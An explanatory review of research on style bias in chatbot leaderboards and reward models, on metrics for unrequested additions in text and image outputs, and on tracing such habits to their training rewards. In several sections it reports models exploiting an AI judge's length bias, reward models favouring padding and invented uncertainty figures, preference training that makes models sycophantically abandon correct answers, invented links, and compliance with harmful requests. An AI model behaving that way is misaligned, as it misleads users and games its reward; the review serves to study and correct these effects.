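Researchers have tried to remove the influence of style from votes statistically. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the best-known method, style control, for the leaderboard then called Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now Arena. The ordinary leaderboard fits a Bradley–Terry model with one strength for each chatbot. Style control adds four terms:

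log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ₁ × length difference + γ₂ × list difference + γ₃ × heading difference + γ₄ × bold difference

LMSYS divides each difference by the two answers' combined total, so 20 extra tokens count for more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. It then standardizes the results. Logistic regression estimates the chatbots' strengths and the four coefficients (γ) together, which it can do because each chatbot's answers vary in style. If longer answers tend to win whichever chatbot wrote them, the regression attributes those wins to length instead of to the chatbot.

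The coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Each is the change in log-odds for a difference of one standard deviation.

Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B in 60% of votes, and A's answers are one standard deviation longer but similarly formatted (invented figures). A's lead in log-odds is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Subtracting 0.249 for length leaves 0.156, which corresponds to winning 54% of votes. On the Elo scale, A's lead shrinks from 70 points to 27.

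Controlling for all four features also changed real rankings. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus only to 14th, but controlling for formatting alone moved it to 8th, so its plain formatting had probably lowered its rank more than its brevity had.

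LMSYS concluded that formatting had only a minor effect once length was controlled, which seems to conflict with the 19 points that Movva and colleagues reported. They used newer votes, dropped questions with objectively correct answers, and measured formatting as one overall feature instead of three separate counts. Any of these could explain the difference, so the small coefficients from 2024 are a poor guide to how much formatting matters now.

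### Win rates at equal length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied a similar correction to an AI judge. AlpacaEval gives a chatbot 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers fitted this formula to the judge's choices:

chance of beating the baseline = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

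The model term represents the chatbot's general strength, and the instruction term accounts for instructions that suit one model better than the other. The length term flattens out for large differences, since an extra paragraph matters less when one answer is already much longer than the other. Dubois and colleagues predicted the win rate at equal length by setting the length term to zero and averaging the resulting chances of winning over all the instructions.

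Before the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was told to be concise or verbose. Afterwards, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The chatbots that lost the most places were open models trained with human feedback. A Snorkel model that combined DPO with best-of-16 selection fell eight places, while a 2023 version of GPT-4 with answers less than half as long rose 20. Dubois and colleagues consider these changes in rank consistent with open models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

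The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models in the comparison, the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The closer agreement suggests that the AI judge had overvalued length compared with people. It doesn't show that length is worthless, because Arena's human voters favoured longer answers too. Style control corrects the human votes themselves, but there is no comparable outside ranking to check the result against.

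### Does the correction remove real quality?

Critics object that a better chatbot may write longer answers because it includes more useful information. Controlling for length would then underrate the chatbot. LMSYS accepts that this could happen and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate.

The size of the problem depends on how much of the length coefficient reflects useful content. In the invented example, if half of it does, the fair correction is about 0.125, and A's lead is 49 Elo points instead of 27. The votes alone can't determine the right share.

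Scale AI's results suggest that such coefficients reflect more than users' taste. Its regression also controls for loading time, and users favoured slower answers. Scale AI suspects that people unconsciously take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but allows that an unmeasured factor may be responsible. Slower models may give better answers, for instance, in which case the loading-time coefficient partly measures quality, and the length coefficient may too.

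The main reply is that a length-controlled ranking has a narrower purpose. Dubois and colleagues state that they assume the reader wants to compare models as if their answers were equally long. Someone who wants to know which chatbot people prefer when answers are left at their usual length can use the uncorrected ranking.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) objects instead that many requests have no well-defined expected length. The researchers trained a model to obey length instructions and moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% just by changing the target length. They propose stating the desired length in the prompt, which removes the ambiguity but doesn't show what users want when they don't specify a length.

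Experiments with rewritten answers help separate length from content. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' audit, people chose the padded version of an answer only about a third of the time. Longer answers won about two thirds of the time in Scale AI's votes, where the extra length could also add content. The prompts and voters differed, and the audit was small, but the contrast suggests that people prefer longer answers mainly for their content. If so, style control penalizes chatbots too heavily when their extra length is useful. Raw votes are also a risky training target, because a reward model can learn to favour length without learning to recognize the content that makes it useful.

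### What leaderboards do now

AlpacaEval's judge and baseline are far behind current models, so its win rates are mainly of historical interest. Style control is still in use. In 2026 the user andreferretti reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that Arena's style-controlled text data was missing a recent model, and a staff member updated it. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended style control to cover the number of emoji and the emotional tone of an answer.

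Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that the company doesn't apply style control everywhere. In August 2025 it made the ordinary Bradley–Terry model the default again on its leaderboard for search-based answers, after noticing that style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 it added corrections for bias towards the answer on the left and bias towards models from the same company as earlier replies in the conversation.

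Such corrections cover only the features someone has listed, but developers can tune a model for any feature that wins votes. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customized "to optimize for human preference". LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and LMArena then tightened its own rules.

Arena's leaderboard for agents, Agent Arena, launched in June 2026 and measures what people do after an answer, such as whether they download a file, express disapproval or try again. These signals come closer to recording the effort of undoing unwanted work. They also need care, because a measure called steerability at first credited models for fixing mistakes after a correction but not for avoiding them, and Arena changed it in September.

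### Users who want different things

A vote total can accurately show what the majority prefers and still be wrong for many people. Of the features Movva and colleagues examined, annotators' preferences varied most on bullet points. The researchers estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs, based on a bell curve fitted to their choices rather than a direct count. If optimization made bullet points nearly universal, this group would almost always get the format they like less.

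Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, claim much greater disagreement. They ranked chatbots separately for 115 active Chatbot Arena users and compared each ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings and only 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores. But these users averaged 59 different queries each, so each of the dataset's 20 chatbots appeared only about six times per user on average. With so few votes, even people with identical tastes would produce rather different rankings. Bradley–Terry estimates are especially unstable when a chatbot has won or lost all its comparisons, which may be why that correlation is so much lower.

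Asking people about their general priorities doesn't reveal much about the style they prefer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed ratings by 1,396 people who had first scored the importance of qualities such as factuality and helpfulness. The survey didn't mention length or formatting, but both were at least as closely associated with the ratings as text measures designed to capture the surveyed qualities. People may not realize that length influences them, or they may use it as a clue to how informative an answer is. The median answer had only 57 words, so a preference for longer answers in this study doesn't imply that people like very long ones.

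Specific requests were more informative. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had asked in an earlier conversation. Such tastes are harder to infer from ratings. Individuals differed consistently in how much weight they gave length, but most had only about six conversations. Personal information improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's pooled choices improved them by 1.11 points.

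*Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) argues for short answers by default, partly to save energy, with users asking for more when they want it. This works well when users can tell that something is missing, but less well for someone like a traveller who doesn't know to ask about a visa. None of these studies gave people a concise default for several weeks and measured how often they asked for more, how often they missed something they needed, and whether they kept the setting.

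## How can additions be detected and measured?

Researchers have to detect an addition before they can ask whether users want it. Most automatic metrics measure whether an output contains what the user requested, and few measure what else it contains.

Suppose a user asks an image generator for a cat, a chair, a lamp and a window. The picture has all four, plus a rug, a bookshelf, a plant, a painting, a teacup and a clock. Two standard measures describe the result:

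recall = requested elements present / all requested elements = 4/4 = 1.0

precision = requested elements present / all elements present = 4/10 = 0.4

A metric based only on recall gives this crowded picture the same full score as a picture with just the four requested things. For example, SGScore, from *What Makes a Scene?* (2024), combines only the shares of requested objects and requested relationships that appear. Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, argue that such metrics give only a lower bound on performance, and that researchers should also measure what a generator adds beyond the prompt. They classify these additions but don't offer a metric.

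### What counts as one element?

Recall is easier to measure than precision because the request already lists the elements to check. Precision requires a list of everything in the picture, and that list can always be made more detailed. If the bookshelf holds 40 books and each book counts, the picture has 50 elements and its precision falls to 0.08. If the six extras count together as "furnishings", precision rises to 0.8. Precision scores are comparable only when the same rule is used to divide every output into elements. Code has a more natural unit, the block of changed lines, which is why Goel and colleagues could compute necessity, a form of precision, for thousands of patches.

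Some things the prompt doesn't mention also belong in the picture. A window needs a wall, for example, and few people would call the wall an addition. Kasaei and Rohban's definition of an extra object doesn't exempt such things. In their example, a request for "a bowl of apples" produces apples and oranges, but the definition would also count the table under the bowl. They do exempt attributes and relationships that the prompt implies, but defaults remain a problem. They count it as an extra attribute when "a doctor" is drawn as a man in a white coat, but a single picture can't show whether the model draws doctors that way by default.

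Huang and colleagues' benchmark looks for objects that a prompt mentions but doesn't call for, such as the tiger in "as fierce as a tiger". To test whether such an object belonged in the picture anyway, they replaced its name with a blank, generated new pictures, and counted how often it still appeared. It appeared in at most 9% of pictures for any combination of generator and prompt type. With the name left in, the eight generators wrongly included the object in 41% to 73% of pictures, so most of these objects appeared because the prompt had mentioned them. The 41–73% range isn't typical of ordinary use, because most of the prompts entered the benchmark only after a generator had failed on them. The test also needs a word to blank out, so it can't determine whether an object the prompt never mentioned, such as a bookshelf in a room, belongs in the picture.

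### Why prompt-match scores miss the extras

Many image benchmarks turn the prompt into questions. In *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (2023), or DSG, a language model breaks the prompt into small facts, works out which facts depend on others, and writes a yes-or-no question for each fact. A second model answers the questions from the image, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. For the example above, the questions would cover the presence of a cat, a chair, a lamp and a window. All four answers are "yes", so the score is 1.0, and no question is about the bookshelf.

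DSG's developers report precision and recall for the questions, not the picture. Precision is the share of questions that follow from the prompt, and recall is the share of the prompt's facts that the questions cover. *VisualPrompter* (2025) cites values of 98.3% and 96.0% as evidence of near-perfect reliability. Even if both were 100%, the six extras would not change the score. Such questions detect an extra only when the prompt limits it, for instance by asking for exactly two cups.

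Some evaluators are instructed to accept additions. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) uses an AI judge whose instructions allow a picture to contain elements the prompt doesn't mention. That is reasonable for testing whether a generator omits requested elements, but a high score doesn't show that it avoids adding unrequested ones.

Other scorers favour at least one kind of extra. Huang and colleagues compared pairs of pictures made by the same generator from the same prompt, where one over-realized the object and the other handled it correctly. CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches a text, scored the over-realized picture higher in roughly 65% of pairs, as did PickScore and HPSv2. This is probably because all three compare the picture with the words of the prompt, which include "tiger". An AI judge, Claude Opus 5, did better, on average scoring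 pictures that correctly left the object out above over-realized ones for three of the four types of prompt.

### Lost content and added content

Automatic prompt rewriting can also change what the user asked for. In *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards*, Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026) describe a system that repeatedly rewrites a short prompt to raise the score of the resulting pictures. To check for drift, an AI judge compares the original and final prompts on style, entities, attributes, counts and relations. It records drift when the rewrite removes or contradicts something the original stated.

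The judge found no drift of any kind in their system on 64 prompts for each of two rewards. One of those prompts was "A car drives on a road", which the system rewrote as a classic cream-colored car on a sunlit Mediterranean road, with olive trees, lavender fields, golden hills and distant villages under a clear blue sky. The car and the road are still there, so this doesn't count as drift. But only two of the seven entities in the rewrite were in the original prompt, so its precision is 2/7, or 0.29.

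The judge's instructions say that adding compatible style or visual details is not style drift. An older rewriting system, Promptist, added the names of two painters and the phrase "Trending on artstation" to the same prompt. Its rewrites also showed no style drift on this set, because a rewrite cannot drift from a style that the prompt never specified.

Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether the rewriting preserved the user's request, and their test suits that question. Their system is supposed to fill in details. The rubric did detect real failures in another rewriter, PAG, which lost or contradicted an entity in 37.5% of prompts when used with a reward it hadn't trained on. But a rewriter can add any number of details and still have a drift rate of zero. The judge also sees only the two prompts, so it would miss anything the generator adds by itself.

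### Metrics that do count additions

A few image metrics penalize additions. *FRABench and UFEval* (2025) includes an object score that drops when objects are missing or when there are extra ones, so a low score could mean either. *FVH-Bench* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by scoring unrequested additions as a separate dimension.

*Evaluating Hallucination in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Scene-Graph based Question-Answering Agent* (2024) describes a method that builds a graph from the picture instead of the prompt and bases its questions on that graph. The researchers used human evaluations to derive criteria for which extra objects are unreasonable, and annotators scored 12,000 pictures made from 1,000 prompts. This approach handles implied elements more directly than a formal definition does because people decide what belongs, though their judgments may not carry over to other kinds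 of prompts.

The most detailed scoring rule comes from Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*. For each picture, one AI model writes a list of weighted criteria and another decides which ones apply. Positive criteria cover what the prompt requires. Negative criteria cover faults the generator introduced, including invented objects. The score is

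max(0, (positive points earned − penalties) / positive points available) × 100

One prompt asked for a mailbox shaped like a car. The generator FLUX.2 earned 44 of 54 available points, losing 10 because the mailbox didn't look like a car. Penalties then took off 6 points for broken geometry, 5 for extraneous objects or text, and 6 for garbled characters on the sign. The final score was (44 − 17)/54, or 50%.

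The extras therefore lowered the score by about 9 points out of 100. The penalty would have been the same for one extra sign or six, because the criterion is either triggered or not. The judge also gave full credit for a sign reading exactly "1118 PRINTERY RD." but then penalized the same sign for illegible or incorrect characters. Without that penalty the score would be 61. One example can't show how common such conflicts are, but here one doubtful verdict lowered the score more than the entire penalty for additions.

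Additions to text are simpler to measure when the shortest good answer is known. Borisov and colleagues count the characters in a reply, subtract the number in their minimal sufficient answer, and set any negative result to zero. If the minimal answer is "George Orwell" (13 characters), the reply "George Orwell wrote 1984." (25 characters) has an excess of 12. Their benchmark has 304 prompts of three kinds: messages too vague to answer, factual questions, and requests for one line of code. A model's overall score is the average of its median excess on each kind.

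GPT-3.5-Turbo had the lowest overall excess of the 76 models, at 23 characters. The separate medians are more informative than this overall figure. GLM-4.7, for example, added only 2 characters to the typical line of code but 138.5 to its typical reply to a vague message, where a short question would have been enough. Newer models tended to add more, but the correlation with release date was weak (0.21).

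This measure doesn't show whether a reply is correct. The wrong answer "Saturn" would have an excess of zero on the question about the largest planet. Borisov and colleagues accept this because they chose questions that almost any chatbot gets right. A character count also can't distinguish a useful warning from an empty compliment, so the method works only where nearly everyone agrees that the short answer is enough.

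### Finding habits that nobody listed

All of these measures require someone to say in advance what was requested or what to look for. So do skew and miscalibration, which cover only features researchers have already chosen and would miss an addition nobody expected, such as goblins. Three recent methods try to find the features automatically.

Movva and colleagues built theirs, called What's In My Human Feedback?, to explain preference data. It works as follows:

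1. Convert both answers in each preference pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one from the other. The result represents how the answers differ.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small network learns to rebuild each difference from a few features out of a fixed set, here about four out of 32 for each pair. Using so few makes it more likely that each feature corresponds to something a person could name.
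3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, and ask it to describe what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis".
4. Check the description. Another language model reads up to 300 new pairs and uses only the description to decide which answer has more of the feature. The feature survives only if these decisions correlate with its actual values.
5. Estimate how the feature relates to people's choices.

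The last step is a logistic regression:

chance that A wins = logistic(α + β × feature + γ × difference in word count)

The word-count term holds length constant. To make β easier to interpret, Movva and colleagues convert it into a change in the predicted win rate. The 19-percentage-point figure reported earlier for Markdown formatting on LMArena comes from this calculation.

The first four steps don't use the preference labels, so before anyone pays for the labels, these steps show what a reward model could learn from the dataset. For instance, if both answers in every pair had lists, no reward model could learn from those pairs whether people like lists.

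To test how much the features capture, Movva and colleagues used them to predict which answer people chose. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random case where answer A won above a random case where it lost. Guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.672, and a reward model trained on the full text averaged 0.766. Across the seven datasets, the features recovered 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing. That is a lot for about four features per pair, but the unexplained third could include habits too rare or too subtle to be among the 32 features, such as a word that appears in 1% of answers.

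Some evidence also suggests that the features match people's own reasons. In one dataset, 60.4% of annotators' written explanations matched at least one feature active for the corresponding pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The features are still only correlated with the choices, because nobody edited an answer to add or remove one. Each regression includes only one feature and length, so anything else that accompanies the feature can affect β. For example, answers with headings might also cover the question more fully, and voters might choose them for that reason. In the French arena votes, the association between lists and voters' choices shrank by more than half after adjusting for other formatting. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature whether or not it caused anyone's choice. A correlation is therefore a good reason to suspect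 that training will spread a habit, even though it is weak evidence that people like the habit.

### Testing explanations on the reward model

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) study the reward model instead of the votes. They train a language model to compare two answers and suggest, in a sentence, which behaviour the reward model preferred in the higher-scoring one. They then test each suggestion by editing both answers. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower its score.

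Requiring both results protects against the rewriting side effects that RATE also corrects for. A rewriter that tidies up every answer will tend to raise the score in both tests, so the suggestion will fail the second. The protection is incomplete, because adding a behaviour usually makes an answer longer and removing it makes the answer shorter. The rewriter is instructed to preserve length, but a reward model that scores longer answers higher could still make many different suggestions look correct.

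He and colleagues then trained the explainer on the results to prefer suggestions that had passed both tests. For one reward model, this raised the share that passed both from 32% to 48%, while GPT-4o reached 36% without this training. The 48% was the best result for any combination of explainer and reward model. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of suggestions would pass both tests.

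From 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, the researchers identified six suspicious preferences. Four involve extra content: padding, repeating the user's own details, broadening the scope, and adding precise statements of uncertainty. Their examples all start from the answer "You can expect around 70% accuracy." The broadened version also mentions precision and recall, which the user hadn't asked about. The version with precise uncertainty adds "roughly 80–90% confidence", a figure with no basis in the user's question. Finding the preference for such figures is useful because tests of hedging usually add a vague phrase like "I'm not entirely sure", which lowers scores.

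The evidence for these six is thin. He and colleagues don't report how large each preference is or how often it affects a choice. The same reward model also appeared to favour direct answers with little unnecessary commentary, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for padding. It may favour each in different contexts, or some of the explanations may be wrong. Although the explainer isn't limited to a fixed list, its training data included the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues built to test length, jargon, flattery and similar features, so it is less surprising that it found padding and polished technical language.

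### Patterns a program can check

The third method is less flexible but more precise. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has a language model read samples from a dataset and propose surface patterns, such as "has more than ten list items", each written as a line of code that returns true or false. The program runs every pattern on every example, tests whether the pattern is associated with a label, and keeps only associations that also hold in a separate part of the data. Anyone can rerun the code and get the same answer, which isn't true of an AI judge's opinion about whether a text is padded.

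A further step is to edit a pattern out of a text and check whether a model's prediction changes. Ravuru and Srivastava did this with text classifiers, which sort texts into categories, and their results show that a pattern can correlate with a label in the data without affecting a model's predictions. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, they found ten patterns associated with the labels. The classifier BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern that multiplied the odds of a label by ten affected neither classifier.

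Ravuru and Srivastava didn't take this further step for preference data. They ran only the discovery stage on RewardBench 2, the benchmark for reward models, so their results describe the benchmark's answers and not any reward model's behaviour. In the Focus part, length and formatting were the main signs of a rejected answer. This finding is better read as a shortcut in the test, because a reward model could do well on it just by penalizing length and formatting. The paper presents it as recovering known biases of reward models, but the known bias is usually a preference for long, formatted answers, which are the wrong ones here. In another part, which tests precise instruction-following, none of 95 candidate patterns survived.

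UNMASK can find only patterns that a short piece of code can recognize, such as the number of headings or words. Flattery, vagueness and changes of topic have no reliable surface form, and Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the method misses shortcuts based on meaning or style. A distinctive word like "goblin" would be easy to check for, but only if the language model identified it in the samples and proposed it.

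## How can an addition be traced to the reward that caused it?

Counting a model's additions doesn't show what caused them. A chatbot's bulleted lists could come from its reward, from the web pages it first learned from, or from an instruction the user never sees. Researchers can test these possible causes by changing one part of the system and leaving the rest alone, since each cause would lead to a different result.

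| Possible cause | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The base model already shows the habit when it writes a usable answer |
| Imitation of example answers | The habit appears after supervised fine-tuning, before any reward, and disappears if developers edit it out of the examples |
| System prompt | The habit changes with the prompt while the weights stay the same |
| Automatic prompt rewriting | The rewritten prompt asks for the content, and the habit stops when the generator receives the original prompt |
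| Sampling settings | The habit becomes more or less common as the randomness of sampling changes |
| Reward | The habit grows during reward optimization and changes when only the reward changes |

System prompts, rewriting and sampling are the easiest to check because nobody has to train a model, but the results can mislead. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched Claude models for misplaced habits and found fewer when they included Anthropic's published system prompts, so removing a prompt can expose a habit that the prompt was suppressing. With randomness turned off, a model always picks the most likely next piece of text, so a mild tendency may appear in nearly every answer. Best-of-n sampling differs from other sampling settings because it is itself a form of reward optimization.

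Pretraining is harder to test because a base model rarely behaves like a chatbot. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, studied seven habits of the open model OLMo 3, including bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. Before supervised fine-tuning, the model gave a usable answer only 14.5% of the time. When they counted only usable answers, its habits looked more like those of the fine-tuned model, although a gap remained for bold text and validating feelings. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore have overstated the effect of fine-tuning.

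Some habits clearly come from imitation. Tülu 3, an open chatbot built on Llama 3.1, often ends solutions to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". Murray and colleagues found the phrase in 93% of the fine-tuning examples with that two-part format. When they deleted the phrase and retrained the model, it never used it, so pretraining wasn't the source. Imitation can also produce a habit indirectly. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research in which fine-tuning on warmer conversations, with no preference training, made five models about 40% more likely to affirm users' false beliefs.

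A reward can then amplify a habit that imitation introduced, so what made the habit common may differ from what started it. Researchers can test the reward's part in four main ways. The first three, from weakest to strongest, are comparing checkpoints, auditing the scorer, and training twin models that differ only in the reward. The fourth is removing suspect preference pairs and retraining. If the habit fades, the evidence is as strong as a twin experiment's and also traces the habit back to the preference data, but if the habit persists, that proves little.

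### Comparing checkpoints

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OLMo 3 saved at each stage of its training. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer with one of 11 replies, such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards left the rate about the same.

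This comparison shows when the habit grew but doesn't isolate the cause, because DPO also brought new prompts, new answers and more training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) calls its comparison of public OLMo 2 checkpoints observational for this reason. The result also doesn't apply to DPO in general. In Tülu 3, which used different preference pairs, the same kind of sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. Murray and colleagues found that DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some of Tülu 3's fine-tuning habits and weakened others, with no pattern they could predict.

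The training stage responsible can change with model size. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how much each stage narrowed OLMo 2's range of continuations in story writing. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning reduced the range by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, reducing the range by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning.

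Each stage also inherits the effects of earlier ones. To separate these effects, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trains models along five routes. All start with supervised fine-tuning, followed by DPO, reinforcement learning, both in either order, or neither. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 OLMo 3 checkpoints, some of which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. If a habit grows in the checkpoints that went straight to reinforcement learning, it doesn't require supervised fine-tuning or DPO.

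### Auditing the scorer on matched outputs

An audit with counterfactual pairs, or a comparison like OpenAI's search for goblins, tests whether the scorer rewards the habit. That reward may have no effect, because the model might never produce the rewarded feature or a second reward might cancel the first. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, therefore proposed examining the trained model as well. They train probes, simple predictors that read a model's internal activity, to estimate what feedback the model has learned to associate with a text, and compare the estimate with the real feedback.

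DPO has no separate reward model to audit, so researchers examine the preference pairs. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) compares how much two answers differ on the intended criterion with how much they differ overall. A large overall difference with only a small one on the criterion suggests that the preference reflects something else, such as style.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used such an audit to predict how training would change a model. They used a sparse autoencoder to find which features were more common in the preferred answers in Dolci, OLMo 3's dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs with DPO. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones across groups of features (R² = 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). The fit was weaker for habits tied to particular kinds of prompt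 (R² = 0.58).

*Predictive Data Debugging*, an account of the same research by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an addition found this way. After DPO, the model included many more links in answers on sensitive topics, and nearly all of them were invented. The researchers also added goblins to a small part of the training data to plant a habit deliberately. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half its answers on one set of tests, and the audit identified the planted habit. Planting a known cause is a useful check on any tracing method, though real causes may be less obvious.

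Blank and colleagues' audit of Dolci, by contrast, suggested that its preference pairs would discourage sycophancy, but training on them more than doubled it. An AI judge found agreement with the user in 5.93% of preferred answers and 6.41% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, it was the preferred answer 10.6% of the time. These findings are evidence against one explanation, based on Shapira and colleagues' theory, that the labels simply rewarded agreement.

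Goodfire also expected DPO on Dolci to increase sycophancy, but found almost no change in its general tests. The increase appeared only with nonsensical physics questions, which the trained model praised. Blank and colleagues used a different test and mostly a different base model, which may explain why they found a large effect. An audit of a dataset can rule out only the specific behaviour it measured, not sycophancy in general.

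### Training twins that differ only in the reward

Twin models start from the same weights and train on the same prompts, so a difference between them is evidence about the reward. Some of the image experiments described earlier used this design. Blank and colleagues applied it to the part of Dolci that raised sycophancy most. No judge had compared the answers in that part. Qwen3-32B, a large model, wrote every preferred answer, and Qwen3-0.6B, a small one, wrote every rejected answer. The large model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one.

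A model trained on these pairs gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed. Both runs used the same answers, so the labels must have caused the difference. The researchers then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation among the trained models.

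Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show mathematically why a difference between writers can act as a reward. If the preferred and rejected answers are independent draws, the optimum for DPO is proportional to

reference probability × (probability among preferred answers / probability among rejected answers)^(1/β)

Suppose 60% of preferred answers and 40% of rejected ones contain a list, and the answers are otherwise alike. At β = 0.5, the odds that an answer contains a list grow about fivefold, even if nobody liked the lists.

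The formula doesn't fully explain Blank and colleagues' result. Only 11 examples in Dolci involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. Pan and colleagues' theory doesn't account for how training on one prompt changes behaviour on others, so it predicts that an answer missing from the data will keep its probability. The sycophancy must have spread through the shared weights.

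Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did, while six other preference methods matched or exceeded DPO. The increase therefore depended on the contrast between preferred and rejected answers as well as on exposure to a sycophantic model's writing.

Twins can mislead if they differ in more than the feature under study. Reversing the labels also reversed every other difference between a large model and a small one. Larger models tended to be more sycophantic, so the 15 runs can't separate sycophancy from everything else that comes with size. The experiment shows that the choice of labels caused the change, but not which property of the answers was responsible.

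### How much of the gain is style?

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) tried to break the effect of preference training into such properties. They left Google's Gemma 2 models unchanged and added a small adapter that could strengthen or weaken internal features, found with sparse autoencoders, at one layer. They trained the adapter on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labelled by AI, using SimPO, a method related to DPO that needs no reference model.

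A language model then sorted the features by their descriptions, using categories such as style (list formatting and punctuation, for example) and alignment (honesty and safety, for example). The adapter raised style's share of the active features from 19% to about 50% in the smaller model and from 12% to about 42% in the larger one. The share of alignment features fell by roughly half in both.

To find out which changes mattered, the researchers switched off the adapter's control over one group of features at a time. They measured the training loss, which falls as the model separates preferred answers from rejected ones more successfully:

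| Condition | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| New adapter trained without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

The trained adapters relied more on style features than on alignment features. Switching off style features removed 58% of the improvement in the smaller model and 21% in the larger one, while switching off alignment features removed only 1% and 6%.

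The last row complicates Ferrao and colleagues' conclusion that control over style is necessary to maximize the reward. New adapters trained without style features achieved 96% of the original improvement in the larger model, but only 70% in the smaller one. Switching off a feature after training shows what one particular solution depends on, but other solutions may satisfy the same preferences nearly as well.

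The adapters also don't represent a working chatbot well. With the full adapter, the larger model's writing became incoherent, so its win rate against AlpacaEval's baseline fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. The experiment therefore measures how style helps a model tell preferred answers from rejected ones, not how much style an ordinary preference-trained chatbot adds. The sorting of features was also imperfect, since some labeled "style" described punctuation in code, which can be part of the content.

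### Removing suspect pairs and retraining

Before removing pairs, researchers need to estimate which ones matter. An influence function does this without retraining the model once for every pair. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply it to reward models:

influence of a pair = −(validation gradient) · H⁻¹ · (pair's gradient)

One gradient is for the error on a separate validation set, and the other is for the error on the pair itself. Each gives the direction of weight change that increases its error fastest. H describes how the training error curves as the weights change. Multiplying the pair's gradient by −H⁻¹ estimates how the weights would change if the pair counted slightly more. The whole expression estimates how that change would affect the validation error, so a positive value indicates that the pair makes the error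 worse.

The validation set determines which bias the method is used to find. Min and colleagues reversed 6.56% of the training labels to favour longer answers, then looked for this bias using validation pairs in which a concise, helpful answer had won. Their method ranked a reversed pair above an unaltered one 80% of the time, and 71% of the time in a similar test with planted sycophancy. In the original human data, people judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. But 38 of the suspicious labels were correct, so a high influence score is only a reason to inspect a pair. The study examined only the reward model and didn't test whether these pairs changed a chatbot.

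Probes can also identify suspect training data. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that they perform about as well as influence functions and run more than ten times faster. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* used them on OLMo 2, which had begun to comply with some harmful requests during DPO. Filtering out 30,000 suspect pairs and retraining reduced this behaviour by 63%, according to Blank and colleagues.

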